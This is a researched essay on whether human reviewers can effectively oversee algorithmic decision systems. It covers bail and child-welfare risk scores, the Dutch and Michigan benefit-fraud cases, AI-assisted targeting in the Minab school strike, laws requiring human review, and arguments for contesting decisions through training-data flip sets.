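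Among reports that should have been marked as mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. They may have recognised these families as high-risk from other information. But if the displayed score mattered so little, it is unclear why investigations of high-risk reports rose so sharply when the tool was introduced.

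De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. The workers heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

The hotline tool had received false inputs, and a worker who had the correct information could notice that something was wrong. The bail algorithm, however, was working as designed, and a judge could improve on it only by predicting people's behaviour better. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the corrected score as the right answer, so their study shows that people can catch a malfunction, but not that they can outperform a tool that works properly.

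### Judges with other aims

People override some recommendations for reasons other than making a better prediction. In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft or fraud offences. Those with low scores received a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail, or for a shorter term. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared otherwise similar defendants whose risk scores fell just above or just below the cutoff for a leniency recommendation. Those just above it, who did not get the recommendation, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The score clearly influenced judges, but they followed only 44% of the recommendations for leniency.

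The researchers then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the score was introduced. The overall incarceration rate for eligible defendants did not change, and reconvictions within three years did not fall. If anything, they rose by about one percentage point. Measuring reconvictions for the whole group avoids the missing-outcome problem, since it doesn't require judging whether each override was right. However, it cannot distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

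Age explains part of the disappointing result. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points added for five or more earlier spells in prison or jail. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the researchers' simulation, it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

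In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. A judge who departed from the algorithm because they thought teenagers were less to blame for their crimes would have made a mistake by the algorithm's standard but not by their own. This defence is weaker in the bail study, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

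Judges also have their own reputations to consider. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who commits another crime causes a judge more trouble than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. The researchers think judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

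Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found something similar in bail decisions. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because they made the consequences of mistakes less serious for judges. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often brought little benefit.

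### Fraud findings in the Netherlands and Michigan

The judges and hotline workers had useful information and the power to act on it. Overseers in some benefit systems did not.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. An official had to review each flagged application by hand, but the system gave no reason for the high score, according to Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Amnesty, a campaigning organisation, says the model kept adapting "with no meaningful human oversight".

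A manual review should allow an official to clear an applicant. But even with more time, the Dutch official could not have learned from the file what had made the application look suspicious, or that nationality might have played a part. The lack of an explanation doesn't by itself make review useless, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County also saw scores without explanations. Those workers, though, had a caller's specific allegation to assess, while the Dutch official's suspicion came from the score itself.

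In Michigan, many people accused of unemployment fraud had no human reviewer. The state's computer system, MiDAS, was "designed to operate without human oversight", according to Bridge Michigan. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93% of those it checked were wrong. Dale (2023), the director of the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, later cited the same error rate in a letter.

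The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of a group of 28,000 past cases and overturned 6,872 (47.5%) of those reviewed, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two error rates shouldn't be compared directly, because they appear to come from different batches of cases.

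The agency caused 72% of the overturned findings by spreading a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost the job would have earned $6,500 that quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, this comes to $500 a week, so the person appears to have earned wages during the eight weeks for which they rightly claimed benefits.

A staff member who applied this averaging rule to the quarterly total would have made the same mistake as the computer. Spotting the mistake required weekly wage figures, which employers were often reluctant to provide. The reviews became effective when the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging and the agency began to reverse findings based on it unless an employer supplied the weekly figures.

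These reviewers could change the outcome, but for many people they did so too late. Bridge Michigan reports that many of those wrongly accused had already had to repay money. In 2022 the state paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit. People had also found it hard to defend themselves. A state audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

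### Maven and the school in Minab

In military targeting, correcting a decision after the strike is no use. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Palantir's Maven software to help choose and plan its strikes. Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

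Press accounts broadly agree that the military's information about the site was old. In satellite images from 2013, the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared a compound. Three years later, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* explains. Analysts had not managed to update all their target records before the war began. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, one analyst had noted the changes years earlier, but the people planning the strike missed the note, and the relevant computer systems did not share data.

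The accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Just Security reports that officials have called an error by an AI targeting system unlikely. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Bloomberg's sources also listed over-reliance on AI, outdated images and staff cuts among the causes, according to Erfan's (2026) newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. These accounts are compatible, because software can process an old record as intended and people can still trust the result too much.

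Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude was apparently not decisive in the choice of target.

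In July 2026, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The public account of what the reviewers saw and did has so far rested largely on unnamed officials.

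EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a person made the final decision. If so, someone had the power to stop the strike. But Semafor points out that reviewers who had only old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They could have found the mistake by comparing older and newer satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

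The pace made such checks difficult. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewers can work in parallel, so each target could have had more than 86 seconds of review. If a check took ten minutes, seven people working at any one time could get through 1,000 targets in a day. If a check took five hours because someone had to find and compare satellite images, more than 200 people would have to be working at any one time. Ten minutes might be enough to confirm that a target matches its record, but probably not to find out whether the record is still true.

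A warning about the record's age might have helped. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says such systems can flag old data and prompt users to look for newer images. Such a flag would give a reviewer a specific reason to doubt the target, which a general duty to approve each strike does not.

After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could make it practical to check every target against recent images. It would help much less if the verifying AI relied on the same outdated records as the first system.

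In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars examined Maven's earlier use in US strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced the system. The rise may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes, but the analysis found no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) also reports this lack of evidence.

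### Flagged training data in working systems

These field studies cover people who check scores, recommendations and targets, not people who review flagged training instances in a working decision system. The nearest evidence comes from the annotators at Uber AI Solutions and the students in Trento, but neither group was correcting a system that makes decisions about people.

The missing-outcome problem affects training data too. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its past refusals therefore have no "repaid" or "defaulted" label for a reviewer to check or an algorithm to flag as suspicious.

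A field study could have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of flagged and unflagged labels without seeing the first reviewers' verdicts. The researchers could then retrain the model with and without the corrections and see which decisions changed. It would be harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better, because the lender eventually learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. To evaluate the refusals that the corrections caused, it would have to approve a random sample of those applicants anyway.

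## Laws and policies that require human review

Many governments let public bodies use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person oversees the results. These policies rarely cite evidence that people can do this effectively. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, court rulings and manuals from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight.

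| Approach | Documents | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person takes some part, or the affected person gets certain rights | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | A person may depart from the algorithm's output | Canada's directive for federal agencies |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The person can disagree, understands the system and weighs other information | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

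Of the 14 documents that emphasize discretion, ten are about risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. In one of them, Allegheny County says its hotline tool should cause few unintended harms because workers are willing to use their own judgement.

### Why Green thinks these policies fail

Green concludes from experiments like those described earlier that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies count on. He also finds that by assuming people can provide it, the policies make bad algorithms look safe.

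A restriction on solely automated decisions is the easiest to evade, because it technically doesn't apply if a clerk approves each decision, even one who approves everything the computer proposes. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review after an automated decision, but by then the decision may already have harmed them, and many don't know they can ask. The documents that require "meaningful" input are meant to rule out automatic approval by a clerk, but none of them defines "meaningful".

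Green illustrates the second flaw with Austria's public employment service, which defends an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. The service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics point out its limits, the service says the output is only a "second opinion" that a person must review.

Green makes a similar criticism of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that can't change any is useless. This is a little unfair to the court, which said that scores could inform sentences but not determine them, and a score can influence a sentence without determining it. But the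 court gave judges no way to tell when a score had gone from informing a sentence to determining it.

According to Green, EU and UK data protection authorities warn in their guidance that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. This is a poor test because the rate of agreement doesn't show whether reviewers override the right decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 50 decisions agrees with the system 95% of the time, whether they correct all 50 mistakes or reverse 50 correct decisions and double the number of mistakes to 100. A minimum override rate would push reviewers to intervene more readily without helping them recognise errors.

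### Evidence before adoption

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses, however accurate the algorithm. For the rest, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green says that judging trustworthiness requires access to the algorithm's training data, among other things.

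If a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only as far as research shows it helps them.

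Green's proposal would also require the agency to show that its overseers can do what it expects of them. He suggests testing the arrangement with laypeople in a laboratory, then with the staff who would use it, and monitoring it after adoption, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

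A drawback of the proposal is that if an agency lacks evidence, people go on deciding without the algorithm, and they may be worse at it. In the bail study described earlier, most judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can pursue other reforms, but that doesn't help the defendants who come to court in the meantime.

Laboratory results may also not hold in courts and benefit offices. It still seems reasonable to ask an agency to give its staff a simple test with planted errors. If they miss most of the errors when they know they are being tested, they are unlikely to do better when they have a backlog.

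### Sham and effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism but would keep human oversight as one safeguard among several. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. The paper is advisory and does not interpret the law.

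Several of its examples involve people who had a formal role but little chance of using it well. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, job centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers forbade overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff could in theory stop incorrect debt notices from going to people on benefits, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more notices.

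The EDPS adopts four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Overseers need a means of intervening, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to prevent harm. An organisation can't create these intentions by adding an override button. The Robodebt staff lacked them because their employer wanted something else from them.

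Another response is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or careless. The EDPS describes six principles by Laux, which include having several people decide together, rotating supervisors, letting those affected go to court, and publishing tests of how well the oversight works. Like Green, Laux would also require organisations to justify using the system. The EDPS itself recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much it helps to have a person check each decision once those measures are in place.

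The EDPS also suggests tests that could be useful for checking training data. Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see, then tells them whether they spotted each one. A dataset maintainer could do the same by adding items whose correct labels are already known to a reviewer's queue. The airport software measures only how many threats a screener misses, so the maintainer should include correctly labeled items as well as mislabeled ones, to measure how often the reviewer changes a correct label.

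### What current law asks for

Article 22 of the **GDPR** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

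Whether this applies to a credit score depends on who makes the decision. A German woman whose loan application was refused asked the credit agency SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, the agency would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

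In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score was a decision under Article 22 if the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. In that case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The ruling closes part of the loophole that Green describes, because involving a bank employee who always follows the score no longer exempts it from Article 22. But the court didn't specify how often people must depart from a score before it stops playing a determining role. The bail judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so an algorithm like the one they used might well fall outside Article 22.

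**The EU AI Act** covers AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in education, employment and credit. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

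For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, *Article 14* requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule may therefore not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products covered by safety legislation, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

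**The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** replaces the UK version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The act leaves ministers to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. It also allows more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

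**California's rules on automated decision-making technology** apply to businesses that use it to replace or substantially replace human decisions on matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using it for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

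### How the tests compare

The table leaves out the UK act, whose test of meaningful involvement doesn't mention competence, information, time or authority. The first row gives the regulators' guidance that Green cites, because Article 22 doesn't describe a proper review. The last row is advice.

| Source | Competence | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on GDPR Article 22 | Required | All available information | Not specified | Able to override |
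| EU AI Act | Required, with training | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Not specified | Able to override or stop the system |
| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not specified | Able to change the decision |
| EDPS | Training suited to the person and task | What is needed to evaluate the decision | Enough for the kind of decision | Able to override without fear of consequences |

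None of the three sets of legal tests specifies how long a review should take, although time is the easiest of the four to measure. A fixed minimum time would be a crude rule, since a reviewer can check a picture of a pedestrian far faster than a loan file. But a regulator could ask an organisation for its median review time and how many cases each reviewer handles in a day. If reviewers spent 20 seconds on a 40-page file, an auditor could conclude that the review was inadequate, whatever the reviewers' training.

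A more basic limitation is that the legal tests concern the conditions of the review, while the EDPS definition concerns its results. Most of the bail judges would probably pass the Californian test, because they knew what the scores meant, had other relevant information and could override the algorithm. But most of them did worse than the algorithm, so their involvement would not have been meaningful by the EDPS definition. Passing a legal test shows that a reviewer could have corrected a mistake, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer usually does so.

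A court would find it hard to test results directly, because it normally has one decision in front of it and often can't know what the right decision would have been. It would be more practical to make organisations test their reviewers on cases with known answers and show regulators the results. The AI Act requires organisations to appoint competent overseers, but Article 14 does not set a maximum error rate for them.

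### Can anyone demand to see the training data?

An affected person's right to information is quite broad, as the CJEU showed in another credit case. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court asked an expert what else she would need. The expert listed her data, the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

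In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. Providing a complicated formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result.

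A flip set answers a similar question about other people's data. The GDPR requires organisations to explain the "logic involved" in a decision, but it seems more likely that this does not include the flip set. The CJEU said that the phrase can cover the use of "personal data and other data", which is an argument for including it. But the court also said that the explanation must let people understand which of their own data the organisation used, and that it must be concise and easy to understand, which a typical flip set of 135 essays is not. Neither this ruling nor the SCHUFA ruling required anyone to disclose training instances.

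Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR generously, arguing that people may be entitled to see the data held about them, to ask what the model would decide if those data were different, and to learn whether equally good models disagree about their case. They also argue that people should be able to submit evidence the model did not consider. A refused applicant who used all of these rights might still not discover that borrower 2 existed.

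The AI Act has more rules on training data, but gives the affected person no right to examine it. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. It also requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data. These duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, and concern the dataset as a whole. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and Article 10 doesn't require it to find out which past loans led to a particular refusal. If it builds the model itself, it is also the provider and must meet the data quality standard, but it still doesn't have to trace individual decisions back to the data.

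Article 10 doesn't set a limit on the number of wrong labels. A provider could run confident learning, correct the labels it flags and report that the data has been cleaned, although the dataset audits described earlier suggest that most of the errors might remain. An inspector would learn more from checking a random sample of labels than from the provider's report. Article 74 of the act gives market surveillance authorities access to training data, so they could legally make this check once the rules apply.

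German law comes closer to a test of relevance. The credit scoring provision that the CJEU quoted in the SCHUFA case requires the data used in a score to be "demonstrably relevant" to the predicted behaviour, on the basis of a recognised statistical method. This could rule out data such as an applicant's shoe size, but it would not obviously help a student who argued that an essay about a memoir was irrelevant to grading an essay about a cyclist, because both essays are the same kind of data.

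### Other people's records, trade secrets and deleted data

Any right to see training instances would conflict with other people's privacy. In the earlier loan example, removing borrower 2 from the training data would have reversed the refusal. To prove this to the applicant, the lender would have to reveal borrower 2's savings and default. Removing the name might not hide the borrower's identity, especially if the lender serves a small town or the record contains many details.

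Borrower 2 has the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but may not know that a wrong label in their record affects anyone else. The applicant harmed by that label has no right to have it corrected.

Training data can also be a **trade secret**, which EU law defines as information that is secret, commercially valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender's records of who repaid could easily qualify. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy, but the CJEU ruled that it can't justify refusing all information automatically. If an organisation believes the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

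This procedure would suit flip sets well. A court could let an expert search the lender's data, read the few records that mattered and report whether their labels were right, without showing the records to the applicant. But the CJEU designed the procedure for deciding how much a person receives of the information she is already entitled to in principle. It does not by itself entitle her to training records.

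The third obstacle is **deletion**. The GDPR lets organisations keep identifiable personal data only as long as they need it, and in some circumstances people can have their data erased. If a lender deletes borrower 2's record after training, the model can keep refusing applicants, but nobody can check the label or calculate its influence. If the lender deletes the whole training set, nobody can retrain the model to test a flip set either. The disputed output may also be deleted. In the SCHUFA case, the agency told the court that it had already erased the score.

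Deleting records protects privacy but makes decisions harder to contest, and keeping every record in case of a future dispute would be a poor solution. A lender could instead limit access to the data to auditors and delete it once the period for challenging its decisions ends. It could also calculate flip sets when it makes the decisions and store the few records they contain. That would retain less data, but later reviewers would have to rely on the lender's own search.

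### When the reviewer takes the blame

Requiring human review also means that the reviewer can be blamed when the system fails. Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The EDPS explains that in an automated system, the person nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

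Green gives the example of Detroit police arresting a man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief said that the technology had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

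The officers were partly to blame, because the system was so unreliable that they had every reason to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. But they had not chosen the system, and the people who had chosen it knew, or should have known, how often it would lead officers to the wrong person. Disciplining officers does not reduce the number of false matches the system produces.

The GDPR and the AI Act place their main duties on organisations, so a regulator would normally pursue a bank or agency rather than the employee who approved a decision. The employer can still discipline the employee. How much an individual should answer for depends on how much control they had. The safety driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was watching television on her phone, which was her own failure, but investigators also found that Uber's system did not do enough to make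 sure drivers were paying attention.

Reviewers of training data could end up in the same position with even less control. Suppose an annotator reviews the flagged memoir essay, finds that its label follows the scoring guide and leaves the label unchanged. If the writer of the cyclist essay later complains, the examination board can say that a person checked the data. But the annotator never saw the cyclist essay, did not set the threshold for an "A" and had no say in whether the board retrained the model.

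The EDPS recommends investigating the whole system after a failure, including its alerts, procedures and working conditions, before blaming the operator. To do this, an organisation needs a record of what the reviewer saw, how long they had and what they were allowed to change. The record would also show when a reviewer had the time and evidence to correct a mistake but didn't look.

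## The argument for overturning a decision because of its training data

Current law rarely lets applicants see the training data behind a refusal. But suppose an applicant could see it and learned that changing one past record would have reversed the decision. Yang, Jain and Wallace think this could give her a strong case for overturning the decision, if she can also show that the record should not have counted. Their argument has four steps.

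1. Changing a small set of training instances would reverse the decision.
2. Those instances are mislabelled or irrelevant.
3. A decision that depends on mislabelled or irrelevant instances is unjustified.
4. An organisation should reverse an unjustified decision or make it afresh.

The paper concentrates on the first step and leaves the last two unstated, but without them a fact about the training data doesn't imply anything about what the organisation ought to do.

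### What a small flip set shows

A flip set is weak evidence that a decision was mistaken. The algorithm is designed to search for one, and in the hate-speech tests described earlier, most of the predictions it reversed had been right.

The best reply is that the reason for a search doesn't matter if the search finds a real error. An accountant who goes through a company's books hoping to lower its tax bill may still find a real mistake. This reply works well for wrong labels but less well for irrelevance, because someone who looks through 6,920 training reviews will probably find one that seems irrelevant to the disputed review.

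A decision can have several flip sets, so a lender might also answer a complaint about one record by producing another set in which every label is right. Huang and Grote discuss a similar problem with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change in their details would have changed the result. In their example, Kenji is refused a job that he would have got with one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer may consider the extra year the smaller change, but Kenji can still complain about the role of race. Similarly, a wrong label that changed a decision is still a ground for complaint even if another flip set contains no errors.

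A harder problem is that the reviewer looks only for errors in records that counted against the applicant. In the five-loan example, suppose the reviewer discovers that borrower 2, recorded as a defaulter, actually repaid. Correcting that label raises the applicant's score from 0.45 to 0.70, above the threshold of 0.5. But if borrower 3, recorded as having repaid, actually defaulted, correcting both labels gives a score of exactly 0.50, and the refusal stands. In a fair review, the reviewer would also check the records that helped the applicant, and would correct every error found before retraining the model.

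### Whether the instances are mislabelled or irrelevant

If the labels in a flip set are right, the applicant can argue only that the instances are irrelevant. This makes the misclassified film review described earlier a hard case. It praised a film for managing to "transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer", but the one training review whose removal would have reversed the prediction was plainly hostile and correctly labelled.

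The two reviews share only the words "sex", "drugs" and "and", but the training review is still relevant because a model learns what words suggest by comparing many reviews that have little else in common. A hostile review that mentions drugs is some evidence of how reviewers use the word. If the developers excluded reviews for having only a superficial likeness, they would have to exclude favourable ones too, and the prediction might not change.

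It can also be unclear which similarity between a training example and a new case affected the model's decision. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that classifies a cat as a carnivore, with a picture of a tiger as the influential training example. One person might conclude that the model recognised the cat family, and another that it relied on striped fur, and the picture is consistent with both. The analysis is conceptual and was not tested on people, but a student comparing her essay with an influential one would face the same difficulty. She might object that the essays are on different subjects when the model had responded to their vocabulary.

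A complaint is more convincing when it gives a specific reason why a pattern that usually holds does not apply to the case. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Linking veganism to fatigue is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and tends to have too much iron.

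The favourable film review passes this test. It mentions sex and drugs to say that the film rises above them, so those words suggest little about this film, whatever they usually suggest. The cyclist essay's writer would need a comparable reason, and it isn't enough that the memoir essay is about something else.

### Whether the decision was unjustified

A decision can be right even if its basis was poor. Suppose the disputed review had instead read, "Wallows in sex and drugs and never finds a plot", and that removing the same training review would have made the model classify it as favourable. The writer could still complain that the likeness to the training review was superficial, but the unfavourable classification would have been right. Anyone can tell that the real prediction was wrong by reading the disputed review. The training review helps to explain the mistake but isn't needed to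 identify it.

This objection is weaker when nobody can check the answer. A lender cannot tell from an application whether the applicant will repay, so a rejected applicant can challenge only the grounds for the refusal. If those grounds include a false record, she has a reasonable complaint even if she would have defaulted, because the lender would have been right by luck.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose judging decisions by the decision-maker's own principles. They distinguish contestation from recourse. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and asks what she could do, such as paying off a debt, to succeed next time. In contestation, she maintains that the refusal was wrong and looks for evidence to reverse it. Flip sets don't help with recourse, since she can't change other people's loans.

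The account has four levels of contestability, which the table lists from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision misjudges the person, for example by refusing someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic | The decision differs from what the person's true details warrant at the chosen threshold | Wrong details, or disagreement between equally good models |
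| Somewhere contestable | The model would decide some similar case wrongly | A counterfactual explanation, or a list of details sufficient for the decision, that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | An estimate of how each detail affects the result that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the first two levels are grounds for overturning the decision itself. Suppose an applicant learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That looks like a mistake in the model, but most models make mistakes about some cases, and the decision in hers may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look for evidence about the person's own case and find three kinds.

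- **Wrong details about the person** warrant reversal if the correct details would have produced a different decision. Huang and Grote's example is Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income on file. The bank could have caught this by checking its records with her.
- **Overruling evidence** is a relevant fact that the model did not consider. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history showing that she wrote the text herself.
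- **Predictive multiplicity** means that equally good models disagree about the person. If 30 of 100 such models would approve a loan and 70 would refuse it, a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding wrongly, whichever answer is right.

That 30% is a minimum, and it doesn't show that the refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Unless the models are almost evenly split, multiplicity seems a better reason to review the decision again than to reverse it automatically.

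A wrong training label fits none of the three kinds exactly. It comes closest to multiplicity, but Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equally good only if developers trained them on the same dataset. It is neither a mistake about the applicant nor a new fact about her. In one respect a label error is stronger evidence than multiplicity, because there is more reason to trust a model trained on corrected data than one trained on a known mistake. But the advantage may be slight. If correcting one label among thousands moves a probability from 0.49 to 0.51, the change mainly shows that the case was close.

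Removing a correctly labelled instance doesn't even have that advantage. The resulting model may be equally good, but Freiesleben and colleagues want the models for comparison to be sampled at random, without regard to the individual's details. A search for a flip set instead selects an altered dataset because it changes this person's result.

### Reversal or a fresh decision

Showing that a refusal was unjustified does not show that approval would be justified, because the lender may still lack a reason to approve the loan. Huang and Grote therefore use "revocation" for a range of remedies that includes review, correction, reconsideration and rerunning the decision procedure. For flip sets, the appropriate remedy seems to depend on what the reviewer finds.

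| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A label is wrong, and the decision changes once reviewers have corrected every known error | Reverse the decision, unless separate evidence supports it |
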